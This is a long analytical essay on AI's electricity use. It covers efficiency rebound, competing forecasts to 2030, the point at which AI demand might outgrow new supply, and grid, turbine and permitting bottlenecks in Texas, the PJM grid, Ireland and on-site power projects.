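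The rough estimate from the first section, in which AI work grew fifteenfold as energy per task fell tenfold, helps to show what they disagree about with believers in backfire. Suppose that prices fell tenfold too. Then

15 = growth at unchanged prices × 10^ε.

If demand wouldn't have grown at all at the old prices, ε is 1.18 and the efficiency gains increased electricity use. But the number of active users tripled that year. If demand would have tripled even at the old prices, the lower prices account for only a fivefold increase and ε is 0.70. Electricity use would then have tripled without the efficiency gains, which cut it by half. Electricity use actually rose 1.5-fold, so the gains reduced it only if demand would have grown by more than that at the old prices.

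Nobody can observe how fast demand would have grown at the old prices. It probably would not have tripled, since many people started using AI because companies could afford to offer it free, and long agentic jobs would have been far too expensive for most customers at a tenth of the efficiency. Demand probably would still have grown, because the technology was new and improving. The evidence from 2025 is therefore compatible with efficiency gains having raised total energy use, known as backfire, but also with their having saved a large amount of energy.

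Prices are also hard to compare because customers keep changing what they buy. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., November 2025) found that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling quickly while the cost of running the most advanced models was rising. A customer who moves to the newest model may therefore pay more per task than before, even though last year's quality has become very cheap. This kind of rebound can come entirely from better, more expensive tasks, without any increase in their number.

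Training has a similar rebound. Koomey and Masanet say AI researchers often used efficiency gains to train bigger models, which increased electricity use. A developer with a fixed compute budget will use a better algorithm to train a better model with the same compute, so it saves no electricity. If the better model attracts more investment, the next budget grows and total electricity use rises. Backfire describes that outcome better than their general argument does.

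### The dispute over forecasts

Lovins, who argued with Mills in 1999, thinks today's forecasters are repeating the mistake. He estimates that the energy needed for each AI answer may fall by about 75% a year. At that pace, AI use would have to quadruple every year, or grow about a thousandfold in five years, just to keep electricity use constant. Anyone who builds a power station that takes 20 or 30 years to pay for itself is betting that demand will keep growing extremely fast. Lovins expects many of the proposed data centres never to be built, and fears that other customers will pay for the unused power plants.

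Koomey has also been sceptical about demand. In *Will AI's growth create an explosion of energy consumption?* (Physics Today, 2024), he compared the excitement about AI to the dot-com boom and the overbuilding of fibre-optic networks in the 1990s. He and Masanet see a precedent in the early 2000s, when data centre electricity use roughly doubled in five years and the industry then focused on efficiency. Early in the AI boom, companies bought whatever chips they could get, and they began to care about efficiency when they ran into limits on what they could install. Koomey and Masanet don't claim to know whether efficiency will slow the growth in electricity use as much as it did before.

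By contrast, Alex de Vries, a data analyst then at the Free University of Amsterdam, told Physics Today that AI could use more electricity than Argentina by 2027. He argued that developers want bigger models because they perform better, and that easy improvements to chips were running out. Roberto Verdecchia of the University of Florence added that companies were releasing models too quickly to make them efficient.

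De Vries was broadly right about electricity. AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, roughly as much as Argentina. But he and Verdecchia underestimated efficiency gains, which were very large even as electricity use grew. Lovins underestimated the growth in electricity use. He wrote in May 2025 that signs of AI in American electricity demand had "scarcely yet emerged from the noise", when AI's electricity use was growing by half in a year. His warning about power stations still holds, because a few years of fast growth don't guarantee that it will continue for another twenty.

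### When the supply of power is fixed

All these forecasts allow AI companies to get more electricity when they want it. A data centre with a fixed grid connection can't. Over a year its output is

tasks = power × hours ÷ energy per task.

A one-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.76 TWh, enough for 88 billion agentic requests if each takes 100 Wh. If better software cuts this to 50 Wh, the site can handle about twice as many requests (175 billion) with the same electricity. If customers want all the extra requests, the site's electricity use doesn't fall, and the rebound is 100%.

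Efficiency can help AI keep growing even if it saves no energy. The Jevons paradox is a good objection to the claim that efficiency will reduce AI's electricity use, but not to the claim that efficiency will let AI keep improving when electricity is scarce.

Elasticity still matters in this case because it determines what the power is worth. If the site doubles its output, it has to lower its price to sell it all, and its revenue changes by a factor of 2^(1 − 1/ε). With an elasticity (ε) of 1.5, the price falls by 37% and revenue rises by 26%, while with an elasticity of 0.5, the price falls by 75% and revenue halves. So where demand is elastic enough for backfire, greater efficiency makes each gigawatt more valuable, and companies will try harder to get more.

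A company short of power can also replace older chips with newer ones that do more with the same electricity. Lovins reports that Nvidia's chief executive has suggested retiring Nvidia chips after less than two years and using their electricity to run faster ones. Nvidia has an interest in selling the replacements, but the suggestion makes sense if power is scarcer than money. Better algorithms are cheaper to adopt, because they usually run on chips a company already has.

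The same reasoning applies to training. If the power available for the largest training runs stopped growing and the runs got no longer, chips would still do about 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year, and better training methods would still cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Together, these gains would increase effective compute, which counts both the amount of computing and the improvement in methods, 3.9-fold a year. In the past, training compute alone grew 4.2-fold a year, so effective compute would have grown about 12-fold with the same improvement in methods. At the slower rate, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take about five years instead of less than three.

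That estimate is probably too optimistic about a world without new power. Researchers find better training methods partly by running experiments, which already use more compute than the final training runs. If the power supply stopped growing, experiments, training and serving paying customers would compete for the same electricity, and the search for better methods might slow.

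## When AI demand would outgrow new supply

Most AI companies can still get more electricity, because the world adds generating capacity every year. AI-focused data centres used only 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, but how long supply can keep up depends on how fast their use grows. If the world's electricity supply grows by 3.6% a year and AI's use triples in five years, AI's share will rise to 1.2%. If AI's use instead doubles every year, its share will reach 13% over the same period.

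### A formula for the crossover

Comparing yearly increases in electricity use is more useful. The time it would take AI's increase to catch up with the world's depends on AI's electricity use today (A), the world's (W), and their yearly growth rates (gA and gW).

After *t* years of steady growth, AI uses A × (1 + gA)^*t*, and over the following year it adds

gA × A × (1 + gA)^*t*.

The world adds gW × W × (1 + gW)^*t*. Setting the two increases equal and solving for *t* gives

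*t* = ln(gW·W ÷ gA·A) ÷ ln((1 + gA) ÷ (1 + gW)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first ratio is how many times larger the world's increase is today, and the second is the factor by which AI narrows that gap each year.

With W at 31,800 TWh and gW at 3.6%, the world adds 1,145 TWh in the first year. This is close to the 1,100 TWh a year that the IEA expects to 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. If AI's 155 TWh grows by 50% a year, AI adds 78 TWh in the first year. The world's increase is then 14.8 times AI's, and this ratio falls by a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.036, or 1.45, each year. AI's yearly increase would therefore equal the world's after ln 14.8 ÷ ln 1.45, or about 7 years.

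| Growth in AI's electricity use | AI's increase in the first year | Years to crossover | AI's use at crossover | AI's share of world electricity at crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every five years (25% a year) | 38 TWh | 18 | 9,000 TWh | 15% |
| 50% a year | 78 TWh | 7 | 3,000 TWh | 7% |
| Doubles every year | 155 TWh | 3 | 1,300 TWh | 4% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody has good reason to expect AI's electricity use to grow at a steady rate for 18 years, and even three straight years of doubling would be remarkable.

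The last column is gW ÷ gA, so the faster AI's electricity use grows, the smaller its share of the total at the crossover. If AI's use doubled every year, it would take all of the world's new electricity while still using less than 4% of the total.

If world supply kept growing at only 3.6%, all other electricity use combined would have to stop growing at the crossover. More likely, power companies would have anticipated the demand and built more, or prices would have risen until other customers used less. The crossover is therefore a rough date by which one of those things must have happened, rather than a date when AI would suddenly run out of power.

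AI's growth rate affects the crossover date much more than the other inputs do. EPRI estimates that AI accounts for 15–25% of data centre electricity, below the roughly one-third that the IEA's figures give for AI-focused sites. Starting from 15%, or 73 TWh, would delay the crossover at 50% growth by only two years. Doubling the world's growth rate to 7.2% would delay it by three. The 3.6% world growth rate may be too high for the longest case, in which the crossover takes 18 years. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) reports that world generation rises from 32,402 TWh in 2025 to 43,964 TWh in 2035 in the IEA's latest outlook, or 3.1% a year. At that rate, the crossover would come about a year earlier.

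The growth rate of electricity use, gA, already accounts for efficiency gains. If chips do 40% more computing per watt each year and electricity use grows 50% a year, computing grows 2.1-fold a year. If chips then stopped improving but computing kept growing at that pace, electricity use would also grow 2.1-fold a year, and the crossover would come in less than three years instead of seven.

### Forecasts for 2030

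The IEA's latest global projection is *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), part of its World Energy Outlook published in November 2026. In this scenario, data centres use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, roughly double their 2025 use, and AI-focused sites account for about 75% of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). Electricity use at AI-focused data centres would therefore grow 28% a year, from 155 TWh in 2025 to about 540 TWh in 2030. If that rate continued beyond 2030, AI demand would outgrow new supply around 2040.

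The scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but leaves out pledges with no firm policy behind them (Evans, 2026, *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification*), so it isn't quite a prediction.

The IEA's central projection for data centre electricity use in 2030 has barely changed. It was 945 TWh in April 2025, as Fox Business' *AI energy demand in US will surge* reported, and 950 TWh a year later. Yet electricity use in AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, so the IEA's scenario implies a sharp slowdown. If growth stayed at 50% a year, AI-focused data centres alone would use almost 1,200 TWh in 2030, more than the IEA projects for all data centres.

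The IEA expects a slowdown because chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment are in short supply. It sees most of the potential for higher demand after 2030. In April 2026, it argued that by then investment could have relieved the shortages and people could be using AI in much more energy-intensive ways.

Ostrovsky's estimate for the United States is much larger. If recent growth continues, American AI data centres could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade, compared with an average of 120 GW for all of American industry in 2025. In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI had forecast growth from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, according to Huq (2025). Projected demand therefore roughly doubled within a year.

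Comparing gigawatts with the IEA's terawatt-hours requires an assumption about what share of their capacity data centres use on average. At 70%, 100 GW of AI data centres would use about 610 TWh a year, more than the IEA's scenario implies for all AI-focused data centres worldwide. But 70% may be too high. The world's data centres have a total capacity of 120 GW and will add another 120 GW by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, which also draws on the IEA's outlook. They used 485 TWh in 2025, or about 46% of what that capacity could use in a year. At 46%, the 100 GW would use about 400 TWh a year.

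It's also unclear which growth trend the 100 GW forecast is based on. Ostrovsky says data centre power requirements are roughly doubling every year. Epoch AI put worldwide AI capacity at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. If half of that was in the United States, five years of doubling would bring US capacity to 480 GW, nearly as much as the whole country's average electricity demand today. Reaching 100 GW from the same start in five years would take growth of 46% a year. So the 100 GW forecast, although high, probably already implies much slower growth than doubling every year.

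Two other American forecasts cover all data centres, including those that do little or no AI work. Berkeley Lab's researchers expect data centres to use 9.5–15% of US electricity by 2030, up from about 4.5% now (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). EPRI forecasts 9–17%, about 60% higher than its estimate two years earlier (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*).

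| Forecast | Published | What it covers | Figure for 2030 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | November 2026 | All data centres, world | About 1,000 TWh | Policy scenario that allows for supply shortages |
| Ostrovsky | July 2026 | AI data centres, US | 100 GW | Extension of past growth |
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | All data centres, US | 649 TWh, or 11.8% of US electricity | Numbers of servers and the power they use |
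| EPRI | February 2026 | All data centres, US | 9–17% of US electricity | Planned projects |

None of these forecasts shows AI demand coming close to outgrowing the world's new electricity supply by 2030. In the IEA's scenario, demand from AI-focused data centres grows by an average of 77 TWh a year, about 7% of that new supply. Even if the United States alone added 100 TWh of AI demand a year, that would be less than a tenth of it.

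The United States could reach the crossover much sooner. Berkeley Lab's central forecast is that American data centres will add an average of about 76 TWh a year between 2024 and 2030, while the IEA expects the whole country to add only about 84 TWh a year. If data centre demand grew at a constant percentage rate to 649 TWh in 2030, its yearly increase would pass 84 TWh in 2029. But Berkeley Lab also expects other uses to grow. Its 649 TWh is 11.8% of a national total of about 5,500 TWh, roughly 1,000 TWh more than the country uses now, and the IEA expects less than half that increase. The two organisations disagree about total American supply at least as much as about data centres.

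### Why the methods give different answers

A bottom-up forecast starts with equipment. Smith and colleagues count conventional servers and the accelerated servers that run AI, estimate the electricity each type uses, and add cooling and other overhead. Other forecasters start with building projects. EPRI argues that forecasters can use today's announcements to estimate demand towards 2030, because projects take years to develop and outlooks for hardware production extend three to five years. Nobody has a list of projects for later years.

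Announcements overstate future demand because developers cancel some projects and never needed others. Construction is better evidence of what will be built. The IEA uses satellite images to track 93 purpose-built AI sites, whose capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 GW in September 2026. They should have about 50 GW when complete. Running at 70% of capacity, the remaining 33 GW would use about 200 TWh a year, roughly half of the growth in AI-focused demand that the IEA projects by 2030. Companies would have to start other projects soon to account for the rest, and tenfold growth in two years suggests they could.

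A trend-based forecast extends a past growth rate. Unlike a forecast based on a list of buildings, it allows for projects nobody has announced and uses of AI nobody has invented. But a trend doesn't show whether anyone can supply the power, and an error in the growth rate compounds every year. Starting from 15 GW, demand would reach 81 GW after five years at 40% annual growth and 157 GW at 60%.

The methods also treat efficiency differently. In a bottom-up model, researchers have to assume how much power each server will use and how busy it will be. A trend in electricity use already includes past efficiency gains, so extending it means assuming that demand, after efficiency gains, will keep growing at about the same rate. The IEA assumes both fast efficiency gains and rapid growth in AI agents and other energy-intensive uses. If those uses spread slowly while efficiency kept improving, its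 projection would be too high.

Low forecasts can make the supply problem look easier than it is. The IEA lowered its projection partly because power equipment is scarce, so its 1,000 TWh is an estimate of how much electricity data centres will manage to use, and companies may want considerably more. Citing that figure as evidence that energy won't limit AI would be circular, because it already includes some of the limit. Ostrovsky's 100 GW is closer to an estimate of what companies would use if nothing limited them.

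Forecasts also affect the outcome they predict. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) warns that forecasting too much demand leads to costly overinvestment and higher bills, while forecasting too little raises the risk of blackouts. A utility that believes a low forecast will build fewer plants, and data centres may then use little electricity because little is available. The forecast would look accurate even if data centres would have used much more had the supply existed.

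### The International AI Safety Report's judgement

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on advanced AI by an international group of experts, judged that a shortage of power would probably not slow the growth of compute before 2030, though this depended on investment and policy. It projected that the largest training runs in 2030 would need 1 to 5 GW. EPRI's later forecast for a single run was much higher, at 4 to 16 GW.

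The 2026 edition reaches much the same conclusion. It estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year, and finds that this growth could continue until around 2030 without hitting fundamental limits in energy production or chip manufacturing. Five more years at that pace would multiply training compute by about 3,000.

The judgement looks right for world energy production. A year-long 16 GW training run would use 140 TWh, or 0.4% of the world's current electricity generation. But fivefold growth is slightly faster than EPRI assumed. Combining it with EPRI's ranges for chip efficiency and run length gives 12 to 37 GW for the largest run in 2030. A run at the upper end would need about 16 times the planned capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater, the largest site Epoch AI expects. The world could easily generate that much electricity, but a developer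 might not be able to deliver it to the chips in time.

The 2026 edition also qualifies its main conclusion. It calls continued growth "technically feasible", which is a weaker claim than "likely", and says researchers don't know whether energy production, chip manufacturing and investment can keep pace. In one of its four scenarios for 2030, energy is among several bottlenecks that slow progress. It reports that experts disagree about whether energy constraints will force developers to change their approach, especially after 2030.

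### A thousandfold increase in compute

In the longer run, energy could limit AI because compute has been growing severalfold each year, while the world's energy supply grows by a few per cent. The IEA expects world electricity use to nearly double by 2050, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*. At one doubling every 25 years, electricity use would take about 250 years to grow a thousandfold, while training compute, growing about fivefold a year, would take a little over four years.

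Whether AI's power demand outgrows new supply depends on how much of the increase in computing comes from better chips. The table below assumes that total AI computing grows a thousandfold from its 2025 level and that world electricity supply grows by 3.1% a year. It also assumes that chip efficiency improves by 40% a year until it reaches about 200 times that of the H100, which is Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the ceiling. The table uses the H100 to represent today's average chip.

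| Time taken for a thousandfold increase | Gain in chip efficiency | AI's electricity use at the end | Share of world electricity by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 times | 29,000 TWh | 78% |
| 10 years | 29 times | 5,400 TWh | 12% |
| 20 years | 200 times | 780 TWh | 1% |

Given enough time, a thousandfold increase in compute doesn't have to run into an energy limit. It is almost certainly impossible in five years and would be hard but conceivable in ten. Over twenty years, most of the increase would come from better chips.

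The argument is much stronger for the next thousandfold increase. If chips could no longer become more efficient, computing could grow only as fast as its electricity supply. Starting from 780 TWh, another thousandfold increase would take about 13 times as much electricity as the whole world would be generating at that point. If world generation doubled every 25 years, it would take more than 90 years to reach that level, and AI would have to use all of it. Better algorithms could still make AI more capable in the meantime, but compute would grow far more slowly than it does today.

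AI could speed up the growth of energy supply. World electricity generation has grown slowly partly because demand has risen slowly, and individual sources can grow much faster. Solar generation rose by about 30% in 2025. The IEA expects it to roughly triple by 2035, which would mean slower growth, averaging about 13% a year. If it instead kept growing by 30% a year until 2035, solar alone would then generate about 37,500 TWh a year, more than all the world's power plants do now.

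People might not buy that much solar power under ordinary conditions. But if AI systems could run mines, factories and building sites, they might use some of the new electricity to make more solar panels and machines, which would supply the electricity for still more. The growth rate of such an industry would be roughly

growth per year = share of output reinvested ÷ energy payback time,

where the payback time is how many years a plant takes to generate the energy used to build it and its share of the factories behind it. With a payback time of two years and half the output reinvested, energy supply would grow by 25% a year, and a thousandfold increase would take about 31 years. With a payback time of six months, supply would double every year and the same increase would take ten years. The other half of the output would be available for computing and everything else.

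The formula leaves out most of what slows construction, including permits, land, shortages of particular metals, and the time it takes to build a factory. It also assumes that AI can do physical work. Software can improve a factory's schedule, but people or robots still have to install the panels, and today's AI systems can't do basic household tasks. The reply requires very large numbers of capable robots and a society willing to let them build almost everywhere.

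Forecasters differ widely on how far AI will change the economy. Ostrovsky cites modelling by Epoch AI in which AI drives transformative economic growth, and demand for computing and the power to run it keeps rising well beyond 2030. This modelling doesn't show that supply could keep up with that demand. The IEA's estimate is much more modest, with faster economic growth from AI raising world energy demand in 2035 by 1–4%. Based on today's energy supply, that would be about 1,700 to 6,700 TWh across all forms of energy, more than data centres are likely to use directly in 2030. Even moderate economic success for AI could therefore create more competition for energy from the rest of the economy than from data centres.

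The argument for a limit depends on chip efficiency no longer improving, or at least improving much more slowly than compute grows. The reply relies on building more supply, so it would work even without further efficiency gains, though faster chips would make it easier. But AI can't run an energy industry until it is capable enough, and if getting there takes much more computing, the electricity for that computing will have to come from power plants and grids that people build at the ordinary pace.

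## Why power can be short at a site while world output grows

A new gas-fired power plant in the United States normally takes at least four years from planning to first electricity, about twice as long as it used to. Its output then has to pass through transformers, long-distance lines and a local substation before it reaches a data centre. If any of these isn't ready, the chips can't run, however much electricity the world generates that year.

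Data centres use a far larger share of the electricity where they cluster than they do worldwide. They use 25% in Virginia and about 20% in Ireland, according to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*. An ordinary data centre draws only 10–25 MW, and few local networks have the spare capacity for a gigawatt site.

### From the power plant to the chip

The first wait is for machines. Gas turbines drive the generators, and step-up transformers raise the voltage so that power can travel a long way with little loss. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, a report from SemiAnalysis, found shortages of both. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, give an even longer wait for turbines. A finished plant also needs a grid connection, and Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes how that wait has grown. Developers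 who build their own plants need permits and fuel, which are the subject of Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*

| Step | Wait in the United States | Earlier wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine | 3–4 years | About 18 months | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Gas turbine, higher estimate | 5–7 years | | Crosier and colleagues |
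| Step-up transformer | 3–4 years | About 18 months | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Complete gas plant | At least 4 years | About 2 years | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Grid connection for a power plant (median) | 55 months in 2023 | Under 20 months in 2005 | Works in Progress |
| Air permit for on-site generators | Often a year or more | | Holbrook and colleagues |
| Short gas pipeline, one case in Louisiana | 19 months (planned) | | Holbrook and colleagues |

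The two estimates for turbines may cover different machines. Holbrook and colleagues report that manufacturers' first free slots are now after 2030, a wait of more than four years. Many of the steps overlap. For example, a developer can order a turbine while applying for a permit. The slowest step therefore largely determines the opening date.

Data centres also need transformers and high-voltage breakers for their own connections. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise a site 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because this equipment isn't available. The utility often pays no penalty for the delay.

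Transmission lines can take longer to build than power plants because they cross many people's land and need many permits (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). Where the lines are full, grid operators have to run expensive local plants while cheaper ones elsewhere stand idle. Congestion and similar inefficiencies cost the United States $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before.

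Starting in 2022, some housing developers in parts of West London learned that they might have to wait until 2037 for an electricity connection. The data centres clustered along the M4 motorway were only one cause, along with population growth and electrification. The shortage was in the local network, so generating more electricity elsewhere in Britain wouldn't have helped.

### Why connection queues clog

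Before a power plant or large user joins the grid, engineers have to check that the new flows of power won't overload anything. Works in Progress describes a similar process on every major American grid:

1. The developer applies and takes a place in the queue.
2. In a system impact study, engineers model the grid at peak demand with the project added. They find out which lines and transformers would overload and estimate the cost of upgrading them.
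3. The developer accepts the cost or withdraws. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point.
4. The engineers work out how to connect the project physically and quote a second price.
5. If the developer accepts that too, it signs an agreement and the utility starts building the upgrades.

For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from application to signature was 34 months.

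Most of these queues are first-come, first-served, so each study assumes that the earlier projects will be built. Suppose a line has room for 500 MW. Project A asks for 400 MW, leaving 100 MW. Project B asks for 300 MW, so its study includes an expensive new line. If A then withdraws, B fits on the existing line, and the engineers have to redo B's study and perhaps those of the projects behind it.

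Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have made since 2000. If three requests were ahead of a project's own, and each independently had a 72% chance of being withdrawn, the chance of at least one withdrawal would be 98%.

Applying for a grid connection is cheap and the wait is long, so developers apply early, often before they have customers. Some apply in several places for a project they intend to build only once. The extra requests lengthen the queue, which gives other developers more reason to do the same.

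Grid operators have raised deposits and now require proof that developers have land. They have also introduced cluster studies, in which engineers study many projects together and divide the cost of upgrades among them, so one withdrawal matters less. Works in Progress argues that these reforms are too weak and proposes auctioning faster places in the queue. An auction would probably remove many speculative projects, but if it covered customers as well as power plants, a data centre would usually outbid a housing estate.

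### Texas: requests for five times the grid's record demand

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid supplying about 90% of the state's electricity. In October 2025 it had requests to connect 143.5 GW of data centres. By August 2026, requests from all large users had reached 474 GW, about five times the grid's record demand, and about 90% of them came from data centres. The table compares that total with stricter counts. ERCOT's own classification of the requests comes from National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The last three rows are estimates by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, reported in Life:Powered's *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, an advocacy article.

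| What it counts | GW |
|---|---|
| All requests from large users, August 2026 | 474 |
| Excluded from ERCOT's first group study | 302.2 |
| Second tier of that study | 127.9 |
| Top tier of that study | 66.4 |
| Data centres planned | about 29 |
| Data centres under construction | 4.7 |
| Data centres operating | 3.4 |

ERCOT's three groups add up to 497 GW, so they can't cover exactly the same requests as the August total, but only about an eighth of the capacity reached the top tier. In 2025 ERCOT forecast 33 GW of new demand from AI and cryptocurrency data centres by 2031, close to what Cushman & Wakefield counts as planned or under construction. This suggests the full queue is more than ten times likely demand.

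Deposits haven't been high enough to prevent this. Most large users had to deposit $50,000 per megawatt to enter the first group study, Batch Zero, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is about 0.4% of the typical cost of building a data centre, which is $12 million per megawatt excluding chips.

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres in ERCOT's connection process. ERCOT stopped Batch Zero and stopped giving data centres of 75 MW or more approval to switch on. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that this could delay 49.8 GW of demand (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is more than Cushman & Wakefield's total for all data centres operating, under construction or planned in Texas, so developers would probably never have built much of it anyway.

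The pause has large exceptions. It doesn't cover sites under construction that already have approval to connect, data centres that generate their own power off the grid, or the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's network, according to KERA News' *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres, as DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reported. The state agency began issuing them again in mid-November, but the National Law Review found no public sign by November 28 that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT planned to finish its audit by December 10, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centres when she takes office, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Nobody could have predicted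 these delays from a forecast of energy output.

### Virginia and the PJM grid

PJM, the largest American grid, stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. It includes northern Virginia, which has the country's biggest cluster of data centres. PJM is mainly short of power plants it can rely on when demand is highest.

PJM holds auctions in which it pays plant owners to promise that their plants will be available at those times. The auction for 2027–28 fell about 6.5 GW short of PJM's target, leaving a reserve of 14.4% above peak demand instead of 20%. The next auction, in July 2026, attracted only about 525 MW of new resources, while forecast demand for the year it covered rose by about 2 GW.

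High prices haven't ended the shortage yet. The cost of PJM's capacity auction rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year, but a gas plant ordered now can't open for at least four years. Crosier and colleagues give another reason for slow investment: each new plant lowers the price that its owner's existing plants earn, so companies may build less than customers need.

A faster connection queue wouldn't be enough by itself. About 57 GW of projects have passed PJM's studies and have a connection agreement or the offer of one. But since 2020 developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas, largely because of problems with permits, equipment and finance. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues conclude that the queue is no longer what holds PJM back.

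Works in Progress blames the queue more. It claims that the auction would have cost 63% less if PJM had connected 30% of the renewable projects that had waited five years or more. Both explanations may be partly right, since a project that waits five years can lose its financing or face much higher equipment prices.

New solar farms and batteries add less dependable power than their rated capacity suggests. Grid planners count only what each plant adds when supply is tightest, and a solar farm adds little on a winter evening. The United States is adding over 40 GW of solar and batteries a year, but all its new plants together add only about 15 GW when counted this way, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. They expect 21 GW of new data centres in 2026 and think the country's spare capacity will run out by 2027. SemiAnalysis sells access to the model behind this forecast, so outsiders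 can't easily check it.

According to a forecast for Virginia's legislature, the state's electricity demand could double within ten years if nothing limited it, and meeting even half of that demand would be difficult. Getting local consent is also a problem. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, in the middle of the cluster, voted to pause new data centre applications, according to DCD.

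### Ireland

Ireland has a small grid, so data centres quickly became a large part of its demand. Their share rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, according to figures Marciniak cites from the country's energy regulator. Contracts already signed could raise it to 31% by 2034.

The regulator has responded by requiring developers of new data centres to provide generation or storage equal to the most power the site will draw from the grid. The data centres must also come with new renewable supply, and grid companies must consider whether the site is in a congested area. The capacity rule protects other customers at peak hours, but developers still have to compete with other buyers for scarce turbines.

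Data centres' share of Ireland's electricity demand rose by almost two percentage points a year between 2015 and 2024. Existing contracts would add only about one point a year from 2024 to 2034. New contracts could raise that figure, so the slowdown isn't certain. Ireland has already restricted new data centres while the world's electricity supply was growing.

### Building gas plants at the site

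A developer who can't wait for a grid connection can build a power plant next to the data centre, an arrangement often called "behind the meter". When xAI's first Memphis data centre opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines to run it until a larger connection was ready.

A data centre that is not connected to the grid needs spare generators to cover breakdowns and maintenance. It has to buy these itself, whereas a public grid shares its reserves among millions of customers. The site's equipment must also cope with sudden changes in demand, because the load of AI servers can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. The IEA estimates that reliable on-site gas power requires 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand, so a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators.

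The IEA expects on-site gas to power roughly 15–27 GW of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm equipment orders for such sites, about three to five times as much. Several differences explain the gap:

- With the IEA's spare capacity, 75 GW of machines would serve only 44–58 GW of demand.
- Buyers placed about 20 GW of the orders in the second quarter of 2026, mostly or entirely after the IEA had made its forecast.
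- Some machines will arrive after 2030.
- Others may never run at a data centre. The IEA's satellite images show land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the American projects, and a resale market has begun for turbines whose original projects failed.

To reach the IEA's upper figure of 27 GW, developers would need 35–46 GW of machines, or roughly half to three-fifths of those now on order. To reach the lower figure of 15 GW, they would need about a quarter to a third of them. The two estimates are therefore compatible if many orders arrive late or fail.

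Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of American computing capacity at the end of 2026. Reaching the IEA's upper figure of 27 GW by the end of 2030 would take growth of 73% a year, while doubling every year would lead to 48 GW. Holbrook and colleagues expect several years of growth above 100%, but most of that construction hasn't happened yet.

The IEA also doubts that on-site power is always faster, given the shortage of turbines. Developers have partly avoided that shortage by buying piston engines and fuel cells, which utilities rarely want. The number of manufacturers with large off-grid orders from data centres rose from 12 to 22 in a year. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use over 500 engines of 4.25 MW each to power 1.4 GW of computing equipment.

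Permits can still take a long time. In the United States, a plant that could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year generally faces a full federal review, and stricter limits apply where the air is already bad. At an illustrative rate of 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, a 250 MW plant running all year emits about 241 tons, so a gigawatt plant would far exceed the 250-ton threshold.

Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico has had trouble with both its permits and its gas pipeline. Its developer split the power supply into two plants and requested an emissions limit just below 250 tons for each. The applications drew about 7,155 public comments. In April 2026 the developer withdrew them and redesigned the site around fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and emit much less. In August the state's supreme court halted the new permit proceeding. The gas pipeline's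 contractual opening date also passed before regulators had approved its route.

Air permits are much easier to get in Texas, where one proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant got its permit in less than a month for a $900 fee. So on-site gas can be a fast way to get power in some states, although a project with a permit may still lack customers, equipment or fuel.

### Solar panels and batteries

A solar site needs no gas pipeline, turbine or permit for burning fuel. In Sparks, Nevada, the data centre developer Crusoe and the battery company Redwood Materials have run a small site since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reports that the site was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. At that rate it would be down for about 70 hours a year, compared with about six hours for the average American grid connection.

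At the average American yield, 12 MW of solar panels would generate about 2 MW, averaged over day and night. A data centre that used a steady 1 GW would need about 6 GW of panels, or somewhat less in a desert. To get through a 14-hour night, it would also need 14 GWh of batteries, about 6% of what the world installed in 2025. It would need more panels and batteries to cover cloudy weeks and short winter days, unless it had another source of power.

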